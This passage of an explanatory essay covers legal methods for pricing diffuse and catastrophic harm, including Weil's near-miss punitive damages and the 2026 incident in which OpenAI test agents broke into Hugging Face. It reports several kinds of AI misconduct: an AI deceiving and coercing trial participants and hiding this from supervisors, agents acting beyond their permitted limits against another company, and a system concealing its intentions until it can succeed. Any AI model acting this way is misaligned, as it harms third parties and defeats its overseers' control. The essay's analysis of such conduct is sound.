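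Some harm falls on the public as a whole. If chatbots fill the internet with invented news, even people who have never used a chatbot find it harder to know what to believe, but none of them has an individual loss to sue over. To make a company pay for such harm, someone has to estimate the total without adding up individual claims.

### Sampling the losses

The most direct method is to examine the losses of a sample of users carefully and multiply the average by the total number of users. An expert could pick 400 of the shopping assistant's users at random and compare what each of them paid with the price of the best equivalent product on sale that day. Suppose the average overpayment is $20 and the standard deviation is $60. The standard error of the average is then $60 ÷ √400, or $3, and the 95% confidence interval is about $14 to $26 per user. The total for all five million users would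 be $71 million to $129 million. A sample of 10,000 would narrow that range to $94 million to $106 million.

An American court has used sampling for much more serious injuries. Nearly 10,000 people filed claims against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, over torture, killings and disappearances. A court-appointed expert investigated 137 randomly chosen claims, and a jury used his findings to award more than $760 million to the whole group. A federal appeals court upheld the method in 1996.

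Deterrence requires only an accurate total, but sampling can be unfair to individuals. A user who lost nothing gets the same $20 as one who lost $500, and the company can't contest each claim. In 1998 another appeals court refused to let a judge extrapolate from 160 asbestos cases to more than 2,000, because the companies had a right to a jury's decision on each. The Supreme Court also disapproved of "Trial by Formula" in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). In 2016, though, it let workers at a Tyson Foods plant use average times from a sample to show how long they spent putting on protective gear, because their employer had kept no records and each worker could have relied on the same sample in a separate suit. An AI company that deletes its logs may therefore find it harder to object to a sample.

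The sample also has to be random, and the first people to sue are not a random sample. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) describes the case of Debra Ciraolo, whom jail staff in New York City strip-searched under an unlawful policy that affected about 65,000 people. A jury put her loss at $19,645. Multiplying that by 65,000 gives almost $1.3 billion, but the city later settled a class action over some 50,000 searches for $50 million, or $1,000 each. A settlement isn't an exact measure of loss either, but somebody who sues alone has probably suffered more than average.

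### Market share and raised risk

Sometimes the total harm is clear but nobody can tell which company caused which injury. American women took the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 20% of sales may pay daughters whose mothers took another company's pills, but over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it did.

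The method suits DES because every company's pills were chemically identical and equally dangerous, but AI models differ from one another. Suppose three health chatbots together cause $100 million of harm that nobody can trace to a particular chatbot.

| Chatbot | Share of conversations | Harmful errors per million conversations | Payment by market share | Payment by share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
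| A | 50% | 1 | $50 million | $23.8 million |
| B | 30% | 2 | $30 million | $28.6 million |
| C | 20% | 5 | $20 million | $47.6 million |

If a court divides damages by market share alone, the developer of the safest chatbot pays the most, and chatbot C's developer pays for less than half of the harm C causes. C's developer would also gain little by improving it, because fewer errors would reduce the total damages but not C's share of them. The court could instead weight the market shares by error rates from independent tests, although each company would dispute which questions the testers asked.

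A related method deals with illnesses that might have happened anyway. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's users would have developed a serious infection in any case, and its bad advice raises the number to 1,000. Each patient can show only a 20% chance that the chatbot was responsible. Courts normally require more than 50%, so the company pays nothing for the 200 infections it caused. If the advice had raised the number to 2,000, each patient could show a 60% chance, and the company would have to compensate all 2,000 in full, although it caused only 1,200 of the infections.

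Liability in proportion to the raised risk avoids both errors. If 1,000 infected patients each lost $100,000, each would receive $20,000, and the company would pay $20 million, the cost of the 200 infections it caused. But four-fifths of that money would go to people the company never injured, and the people it did injure would recover only a fifth of their losses. The result also depends heavily on the estimate that 800 of the infections would have happened anyway, which requires a good comparison group.

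Britain's highest court adopted proportional liability in 2006 for employers who had exposed workers to asbestos. Within months, Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue in the case, so that a sick worker could recover full damages from any one employer. Legislators evidently cared more about full compensation than about charging each employer exactly for the risk it created.

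### Asking people what they would pay

Economists can price harm to something that people value but don't buy, such as a coastline or trustworthy news, by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. They use this method, called contingent valuation, because there is no lost money to sample.

The best-known recent example followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle, Richard Carson and colleagues told a national sample of American adults about the damage and about a programme that would prevent another such spill. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the programme if it meant a one-off tax of a given amount on their household. The amount varied from person to person, so the researchers could observe how support fell as the tax rose.

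A simple example shows how votes become a valuation. Suppose 60% of households would pay $100 and 30% would pay $300. Then 30% value the programme at $300 or more, and another 30% value it at between $100 and $300. Counting each household at the bottom of its range gives a minimum average of 0.3 × $300 + 0.3 × $100, or $120. In the actual study, published in *Science* in 2017, the average was $153, or $17.2 billion across about 112.6 million households.

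The obvious objection is that the respondents never had to pay, whereas the value of a statistical life rests mostly on choices people really made. People's answers may also barely reflect the size of the harm. Respondents in the Gulf study who read a shorter list of injuries to wildlife and habitats were willing to pay $136, only 11% less than those who read the longer list. That small difference might be reasonable if the extra injuries seemed minor. In an earlier study by William Desvousges and colleagues, respondents would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, which is harder to defend.

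Under a settlement that a court approved in 2016, BP is paying up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, based on what restoring them would cost. The American government didn't charge the company the $17.2 billion.

The price people put on their personal data can depend on whether the question assumes they already have privacy. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this by giving shoppers real gift cards, either a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that let the researchers track them. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it rather than take the extra $2, while only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. A regulator who asks what users would pay for privacy will therefore get a much lower figure than one who asks what they would accept to give it up.

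### A fixed sum for each violation

Statutory damages and civil penalties don't require anyone to measure the harm, but the total can be far too high or too low. If the law awarded $100 to each of the shopping assistant's five million users, the company would owe $500 million, five times the harm. At $5 each, it would owe a quarter of the harm. Nobody can expect a legislature to guess the average loss for products that don't exist yet.

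The total can depend mostly on what counts as a violation, as with the penalties that Florida and California want from OpenAI. Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Employees of the hamburger chain White Castle scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once.

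### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

In New Mexico's recent case against Meta, the court counted both statements and people. The state sued in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over what Facebook had told the public about privacy and harmful content, not over an AI model.

The penalty took four steps:

1. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading.
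2. It multiplied the statements by their potential audience in New Mexico, which produced almost all of the 43,899,725 violations.
3. Judge Francis Mathew decided that the violations justified the legal maximum of $5,000 each, or about $219.5 billion.
4. On 21 October he reduced the total to $25 billion, about $570 per violation.

The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 and covered data practices, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). The count implies an average audience of almost 1.7 million per statement. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) point out in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that New Mexico had 2.1 million residents in 2020 and only 1.4 million active Facebook users. Many of those 1.7 million may never have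 heard a given statement, although people can hear a company's promises without using its product.

The same $5,000 could have produced almost any total.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| A resident whose data an app linked to misuse had reached | At least 1.1 million | At least $5.5 billion |
| An active Facebook user | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
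| A statement and a potential member of its audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

A different New Mexico jury had used a narrower count in March, in a case about child safety on Meta's platforms. According to the judgment from New Mexico Courts (2026), the jurors had to decide how many people under 18 the violations had affected. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reported that the state had estimated 208,700 teenage users and asked for $5,000 per user under each of two laws, about $2 billion in all. The jury found 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million. The state's penalty for misleading people about privacy is more than 60 times its penalty for endangering children, which is odd, and the difference comes mostly from how the two juries counted.

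Mathew wanted a large penalty because of "the scale, duration, repetition, breadth, and willfulness of the violations", according to Smalley (2026) in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*. Facebook had continued to make its promises after its employees found that it couldn't keep them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, knew of the deception, and senior leaders oversaw a "song sheet" to coordinate the company's public response. Mathew also called Facebook's investigation of misuse by outside apps "willfully ineffective". The company had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about just two apps out of thousands, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

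These are good reasons for a severe penalty, but not for $25 billion in particular. The state had asked for $35–40 billion, or about $800–910 per violation. Meta argued for at most $3.45 billion, about $79 per violation, and said the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1/p rule. The penalty comes to about $11,900 per resident. Even if Meta had only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the rule would justify that penalty only if the average New Mexican had lost about $1,190. By comparison, Meta paid $725 million in 2022 to settle a class action over the scandal, which involved the data of up to 87 million users. In the summer of 2026 it paid 46 other states and two territories a total of $459 million. If every state won the same amount per resident as New Mexico, Meta would owe nearly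 $4 trillion.

A penalty based on audience size makes it riskier to tell the public anything. An AI developer whose safety report reaches a million readers in a state might face a million violations if one sentence proves misleading, so it may decide to publish less. New Mexico could reply that it was punishing deliberate deception, which has no social value, so a penalty far above the harm does no damage. Meta calls the lawsuit "a tax on speech", which is an exaggeration when applied to proven deception, but the penalty also affects honest companies that are unsure whether they can keep a promise.

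Meta has said it will appeal the verdict and the penalty. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the most vulnerable point is counting violations without proof that anyone saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, also a law professor, suspects duplicate counting and questions how many times the same company can deceive one person. If the state courts uphold the penalty, Meta could still argue before the US Supreme Court that it is an excessive fine and violates due process.

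New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, during which interest would accrue at 15% a year. If the full penalty were upheld, simple interest would add $15 billion over four years. Mathew has not yet decided on an injunction, which could include the independent monitor the state wants.

### What repair would cost

A court can also price harm by what it would cost to repair. In August 2026, in New Mexico's child-safety case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, according to News From The States. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* (2026) reports that about $420 million of it is for treating young people. The state's experts had estimated the full cost of repair at about $3.7 billion over 15 years.

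This method doesn't require an estimate of what each teenager lost, and it allows for corrections, since the state proposed returning any unspent money to Meta. But the price depends on which services the experts choose to include, and the method is inadequate when money can't undo the harm. Someone also has to decide how much of the problem the company caused, because teenagers had mental health problems before Instagram existed.

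### What Meta agreed to pay the other states

Most states settled before a judge chose a method for pricing the harm. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for children. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the states had been seeking around $200 billion. Meta also accepted default time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor. The deal still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it.

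Meta's payment is smaller than it looks. The company will spread it over ten years (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), and 30% is due only if competitors adopt the same safety measures and make similar payments, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the total "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow" (Michigan Public, 2026). Meta had earned about $16 billion in the previous quarter. At that rate, it would earn an even annual payment of $1.7 billion in roughly ten days.

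A settlement like this reflects what each side expected from a trial, including the chance that the states would win nothing, and doesn't really measure the harm. The condition about competitors is unusual, and rather clever from the states' point of view, because it gives Meta a reason to want strict rules for the whole industry. But if TikTok and YouTube refuse, Meta keeps about $5 billion for reasons unrelated to how much harm it caused.

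### Flat payments for wrong decisions

Governments have also priced harm spread over many people that was caused by mistakes in their own automated systems. They usually had a list of the people affected, so the main question was whether to pay everyone the same amount.

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. It often demanded back the whole benefit over a small paperwork error. A self-learning model helped officials choose which claims to check, and it treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials and harsh rules caused much of the harm, but the model directed officials towards certain families. Some parents lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

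A few weeks earlier, it had promised each wronged family at least €30,000. It wanted to pay quickly, without first calculating what everyone had lost. A parent who had wrongly repaid €2,000 would receive the same minimum as one who had repaid €25,000. People with larger losses could ask for more, but those claims required the slow individual assessments that the flat sum was supposed to avoid.

Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the authorities accepted more than half of them as victims. The government had first budgeted about €500 million, but later estimates exceeded €5 billion. The flat payment explains only part of the increase, since 40,000 payments of €30,000 come to €1.2 billion. Extra compensation, cancelled debts, payments to children and the cost of assessing claims account for much of the rest. A generous flat sum also gives people with weak cases a reason to apply, and officials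 have to examine every application.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, the government began in 2015 to compare the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. The government would then demand repayment unless she could prove the figure wrong.

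The government could easily calculate the refund because it had a record of every false debt. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million. It returned that money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, less than A$300 per person on average, mainly for the time people had gone without their money. The settlement included nothing for fear or distress, although families had linked several suicides to the scheme.

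A royal commission later uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problems, and lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or roughly A$1,000 per person. Both countries therefore had to add to their original payments, Australia to compensate for distress as well as refund exact amounts, and the Netherlands to cover losses larger than its flat sum. An AI company could probably combine the two approaches more cheaply by refunding the amounts in its records and paying a modest fixed sum for distress. Exceptional losses would still need individual claims.

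### European courts pay only for proven damage

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to compensation, and judges have followed the usual European rule that compensation should not be used as punishment. In one case, the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies, and a man demanded €1,000 because its prediction about him had upset and offended him. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a victim must prove damage as well as a breach of the law, though the damage can be emotional and needn't be serious.

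In later rulings, the Court said compensation must cover the damage and nothing more. Judges can't increase it on the grounds that the breach was deliberate or that the company broke several rules when handling the same person's data. In New Mexico, by contrast, each additional misleading statement added as much as $5,000 per member of its audience.

The resulting sums are small. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 because a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has suggested that €100 might be enough for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of scraped data. At that rate, paying the 1.1 million New Mexicans whose data the suspect apps had reached would cost €110 million, about half a percent of the $25 billion penalty.

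Such awards could still deter if everybody claimed. The scraping affected about six million people in Germany, who could collect €600 million between them. If only one in a hundred claims, Meta, Facebook's owner, pays €6 million. European law relies on regulators to make up the difference by fining companies up to 4% of their worldwide annual revenue for serious breaches. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million over the same scraping. Relying on regulators avoids giving a few claimants enormous awards, but it makes deterrence depend on the regulator's budget and willingness to act.

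### Who should receive the money?

A company has the same reason to be careful whoever receives its payment, provided it pays the full amount. When harm is spread over many people, it can easily end up paying less, because few of them claim their money. In a 2019 study of American class action settlements, the FTC found that in the median case only 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim. Suppose that 4% of the shopping assistant's users claim their $20, for a total of $4 million. If the remaining $96 million goes back to the company, it has paid for only 4% of the harm.

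Sharkey proposes that the money, which she calls societal damages, should go to the others whom the company harmed. A jury would assess the plaintiffs' losses and, separately, the losses of people outside the case. If the jury can identify those people, they could collect their share from a fund without suing. Otherwise, the fund would pay for something that reduces the same kind of harm. For the shopping assistant, the person who sued might receive $20 and a reward for bringing the case, while the rest of the money could pay for independent tests of AI shopping advice.

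Iowa already had a rough version of this when she wrote. Its juries must decide whether the defendant's conduct was aimed specifically at the plaintiff. If it wasn't, the plaintiff keeps at most 25% of the punitive damages after costs, and the rest goes to a state fund. Kevin Wilson, an injured worker at the meat company IBP, sued after a company nurse implied to a doctor that he was faking. Iowa's Supreme Court allowed $2 million in punitive damages, partly because the company treated other injured workers with similar suspicion. Wilson received $500,000, and the rest, minus lawyers' fees, went to the fund.

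None of that money was set aside for Wilson's colleagues. The fund supports legal help for poor people and insurance assistance, regardless of what the case was about. Its administrators had no reliable way to learn of new awards and sometimes found out from newspapers or television. Sharkey proposes that the jury calculate the colleagues' losses and that the colleagues be allowed to claim compensation.

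For losses too widespread to assign to anyone, she suggests that legislators set a multiplier, such as five for fraud by insurers, and send the extra money to a specialised fund. She argues that such payments are compensation rather than punishment, so the constitutional limits on punitive damages should matter less. That argument became more important after *Philip Morris v. Williams* barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case. A company would still object that it can't cross-examine people who never come to court. Her proposal is therefore safest when a legislature creates the fund and an attorney general brings the case.

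Laroia and Slaiman (2026), in *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds*, want states to put part of the money from settlements with technology companies into funds for education, research and the prevention of harm from AI. Their main model is the campaign against teenage smoking that grew out of the 1998 tobacco settlement. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions settlement, which put $2.7 billion into a trust that paid to replace old diesel engines, and the opioid settlements, which specify what states may spend the money on.

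Otherwise, the money often goes to a general treasury. Facebook's $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019 did, because federal law gives the agency little choice. New Mexico's constitution reserves penalties like Meta's for school construction and other capital projects, according to Hendricks. Building schools is useful, but it doesn't help the people Facebook misled about their data.

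A fund doesn't guarantee good spending either. American states have used only a small fraction of their tobacco money to prevent smoking. Laroia and Slaiman credit the anti-smoking campaign with helping cut teenage smoking from nearly 23% in 2000 to less than 2%, but higher taxes, smoking bans and vaping must have contributed too. Telling teenagers not to smoke is also much easier than teaching them which of a chatbot's answers to distrust.

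Judges may want more detail before they order a company to pay for such a programme. In the antitrust case over Google's search engine, Colorado asked for a public education fund. Judge Amit Mehta refused, partly because the state hadn't connected Google's illegal contracts with what people thought of other search engines. He also called the lack of specifics "fatal". A state suing over the shopping assistant would find this easier because it could show that users trusted biased advice and propose a specific way to test it.

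Many attorneys general fund part of their offices from settlements, which gives them a conflict of interest. An office that needs money may accept a large payment now instead of holding out for safer design. Laroia and Slaiman prefer state laws that set a narrow purpose for the money in advance and require public accounts of what the fund spends.

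## How can a catastrophe be priced before it happens?

The methods for pricing diffuse harm all start from harm that has already happened. Courts can't handle an AI catastrophe that way, because no developer could pay for the damage afterwards and, in the worst case, nobody would be alive to receive compensation. For the law to make developers account for this risk, it has to make them pay before a catastrophe happens.

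### Why a judgment afterwards comes too late

Damages stop deterring a company once they exceed everything it can lose, which is why a $50 million company had little reason to prevent a $500 million disaster. Insurance raises that limit, but not by enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says that liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. That would pay for about 700 deaths at $14.2 million each, the US Department of Transportation's figure. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

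Once damages exceed what a company can pay, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Suppose a developer with $10 billion to lose could spend $50 million on a safeguard that would cut the deaths in a possible disaster from a million to 10,000. It would owe $14.2 trillion without the safeguard and $142 billion with it. It can't pay either sum, so liability gives it no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

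Weil also describes a project with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer expects to gain $50 billion. Eight billion deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, come to about $114 quadrillion, so the expected harm is about $114 billion and society should reject the project. The developer's owners would die too, but their lives are a tiny part of that harm.

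In 2024 Anthropic urged California's lawmakers to concentrate on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replies that this can't deter a company from taking risks that would bankrupt it or leave no working courts. Someone could try suing to stop a dangerous project in advance, but lawyers are sceptical of that idea, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

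### Charging for the catastrophe in a near miss

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Courts would add punitive damages in near misses, where the harm was limited but could easily have been much worse.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. The company didn't want the system to behave like this, and it probably couldn't have been confident that any misbehaviour would be this limited. A more patient system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse.

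Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example. A jury finds that 100 participants each lost $100,000, or $10 million in all, and that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

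These damages are for a disaster that never happened, whereas a multiplier under the 1/p rule makes up for untraced injuries. Even if every participant traced the illness and sued, the company would still owe $2 billion for that disaster.

Weil wants two further changes. Courts would treat the training and deployment of some advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, so developers would be strictly liable. Legislatures would require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would have to convince an insurer of that. Weil also discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for the people who happen to sue.

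### The formula

One system can injure people in several ways, and some injuries reveal more about the larger risk than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages among the plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct, that is, the probability of each catastrophe multiplied by its cost.
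- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the harms that the company could compensate.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

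Suppose the clinical-trial system caused $5 million of harm by deceiving people and another $5 million through simple dosage errors. Precautions against deception would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so their elasticity is 0.8. Precautions against dosage errors have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.5. The deceived participants receive $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of dosage errors receive the other $400 million.

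The awards add up to N. A precaution that prevents small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely therefore saves the company only the compensation for those accidents. The punitive damages fall if a precaution makes a catastrophe less likely, even if the number of small accidents stays the same.

This works only if the court calculates CT as expected harm, as its definition requires. Suppose the clinical-trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening. A company that would owe $2 billion after the accident then expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked. The formula can correct for this, because the expected compensable harm is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant's loss is a tenth of that $1 million, so each receives $200 million and the company owes $20 billion. Weil suggests that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually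 done, which is much easier but removes the correction.

### A small chance of losing $10 trillion

The payment depends strongly on the odds, as a simpler example shows. A developer releases an AI agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. The developer can also expect five near misses, all equally revealing. A court that spreads the $100 million evenly across them adds $20 million to the compensation for each.

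| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Added to each of the five near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $200,000 |

A payment of $2 billion might persuade the developer to delay the release for a year, while $200,000 might not cover its legal fees. Informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by at least the same factor of 10,000, and they can't resolve the disagreement by counting past catastrophes.

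The scheme also needs enough near misses that the developer can pay the damages in each one. Weil calculates that if near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm, or $10 trillion if the insurance limit is $10 billion. If near misses are only ten times as common, punitive damages can cover at most $100 billion with the same limit. In the example, near misses are 500,000 times as common, so the developer can easily afford each payment.

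### Deaths and future people

The $10 trillion figure is a guess that depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. At $14.2 million per death, it represents about 700,000 deaths and no property damage. At $3.6 million, roughly what the September 11 fund paid per death in today's money, it represents 2.8 million deaths. Weil wants tort law to count the value of a life to the person who loses it, which would bring jury awards closer to $14.2 million per death.

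The sum becomes much larger if the catastrophe could kill everyone. The table keeps the 1-in-100,000 chance and the five near misses.

| Loss | Total | Added to each near miss |
|---|---|---|
| One million deaths at $3.6 million | $3.6 trillion | $7.2 million |
| One million deaths at $14.2 million | $14.2 trillion | $28.4 million |
| Everyone now alive, at $14.2 million | $114 quadrillion | $227 billion |
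| Everyone now alive and future people, discounted | $185 quadrillion | $369 billion |
| Everyone now alive and future people, undiscounted | $1,534 quadrillion | $3.1 trillion |

The last two rows assume that 100 million people would otherwise be born each year for 1,000 years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life lost a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as one lost today. Some philosophers reject discounting lives altogether, and some doubt that a person who is never born has lost anything. Tort law compensates people who have been injured, so it gives a jury no guidance on either question.

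The total of $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's economic output, is also somewhat artificial. Researchers derived the $14.2 million figure from small risks, and nobody has shown that it still makes sense when multiplied by eight billion.

At these odds, though, a court wouldn't need to decide what future people are worth. The deaths of people now alive make the payment many times larger than a $10 billion policy, and adding future generations can't make the developer pay more. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, the decision would matter, because each near miss would add $2.3 billion if the court counted only people now alive, which a large developer could pay, but about $31 billion if it also counted future people without discounting.

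### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", which doesn't require a jury to estimate odds. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it.) As AXRP describes it, a court would check the accident against a list of ways AI could kill everyone, such as self-improvement, and count how many apply. A fixed formula would then set the punitive damages, with the count as an exponent.

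If each item tripled the payment, an accident that caused $100,000 of harm would cost the developer $900,000 if two items applied and $24.3 million if five did. Lawyers would fight hard over every item, and many items aren't yes-or-no questions. Weil asks what a court should do with a system that is only somewhat self-improving. He also finds the formula arbitrary and sees no reason to give every item the same weight.

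Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and the experiments with mock jurors support him. Most of Viscusi's participants got even the 1/p rule wrong, and Weil's formula is much harder to apply. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that gave similar results, and says a legislature could make juries follow it, but he doesn't think anyone has a good enough one yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

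In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own and ran on a combination of its models, including one it hadn't yet released, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026).

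The agents were under test and not on sale. This affects liability, since Weil points out that strict product liability applies only to commercial sellers. Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, rely on computer crime laws or persuade a judge that the testing was abnormally dangerous. Weil also argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

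The attack looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, because the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test, against their developer's wishes, and the known damage was limited. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected parts of its infrastructure, changed its credentials, hired outside forensic experts and called in law enforcement. The cost of this work doesn't appear to be public.

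Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against cyberattacks, and to publish complete records of what the agents did. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Nothing suggests that Delangue calculated the $100 million from Hugging Face's losses.

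Nobody has asked a court for near-miss damages either. According to eNCA, Delangue said that Hugging Face wouldn't take legal action. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology isn't seeking damages in its suit and that Hugging Face isn't a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The civil penalties California seeks don't depend on how badly the test could have ended. Weil's scheme relies on victims who want to sue, and a company that does business with AI developers may prefer not to. A legislature could solve this by letting an attorney general claim the punitive portion of the damages.

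Suppose Hugging Face had sued and proved a loss of $5 million (an invented figure). To apply Weil's formula, the court would first have to decide which catastrophe the attack had nearly caused. It might decide that similar agents could have disabled hospitals or power grids, or that the attack showed a general tendency to break rules, which could lead to a different disaster after the model's release.

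The elasticity depends on which catastrophe is considered. A more secure test environment would have prevented the attack and would also reduce the danger from other agents that escape during testing, but it would do little about a model that behaves well in tests and causes harm once people depend on it. The elasticity might therefore be close to 1 for a catastrophe during testing and close to zero for one after release.

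The court would then need the odds. Weil suggests that model testers such as METR and Apollo Research could work these out one scenario at a time, by estimating the chance that the model was capable of causing the disaster and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 1% and 0.1%, the risk from that scenario would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from all the scenarios gives a minimum for the total risk, because the testers won't think of every scenario.

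OpenAI would be responsible only for what a reasonable developer should have known when it started the test. Hindsight is confusing here because the attack suggests that the agents were more dangerous than people had thought, but also makes a catastrophe from those agents less likely, since OpenAI now knows about the problem. The records that Delangue asked for and OpenAI's internal discussions before the test would help the court. More than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

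In the same article, the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the inside of an AI system, such as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. A court could reason similarly about agents that break into another company. This would establish that OpenAI was at fault, but the size of the punitive award would still depend on the odds.

Finally, the court would have to know how many near misses to expect. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents. Spreading an expected harm of $100 million over five near misses gives $20 million each, while spreading it over 80 gives $1.25 million each. Most of the 80 probably injured nobody who could sue, so dividing by 80 would make OpenAI pay too little.

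If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there were five near misses, the court would award Hugging Face $5 million in compensation plus $2 billion, $20 million or $200,000, depending on which of the three odds it accepted.

### Missing and suppressed warnings

Near-miss damages can't deter a developer if the first sign of trouble is likely to be the catastrophe itself. The most dangerous AI system might be one clever enough to hide its intentions until it can succeed, and such a system would produce few near misses.

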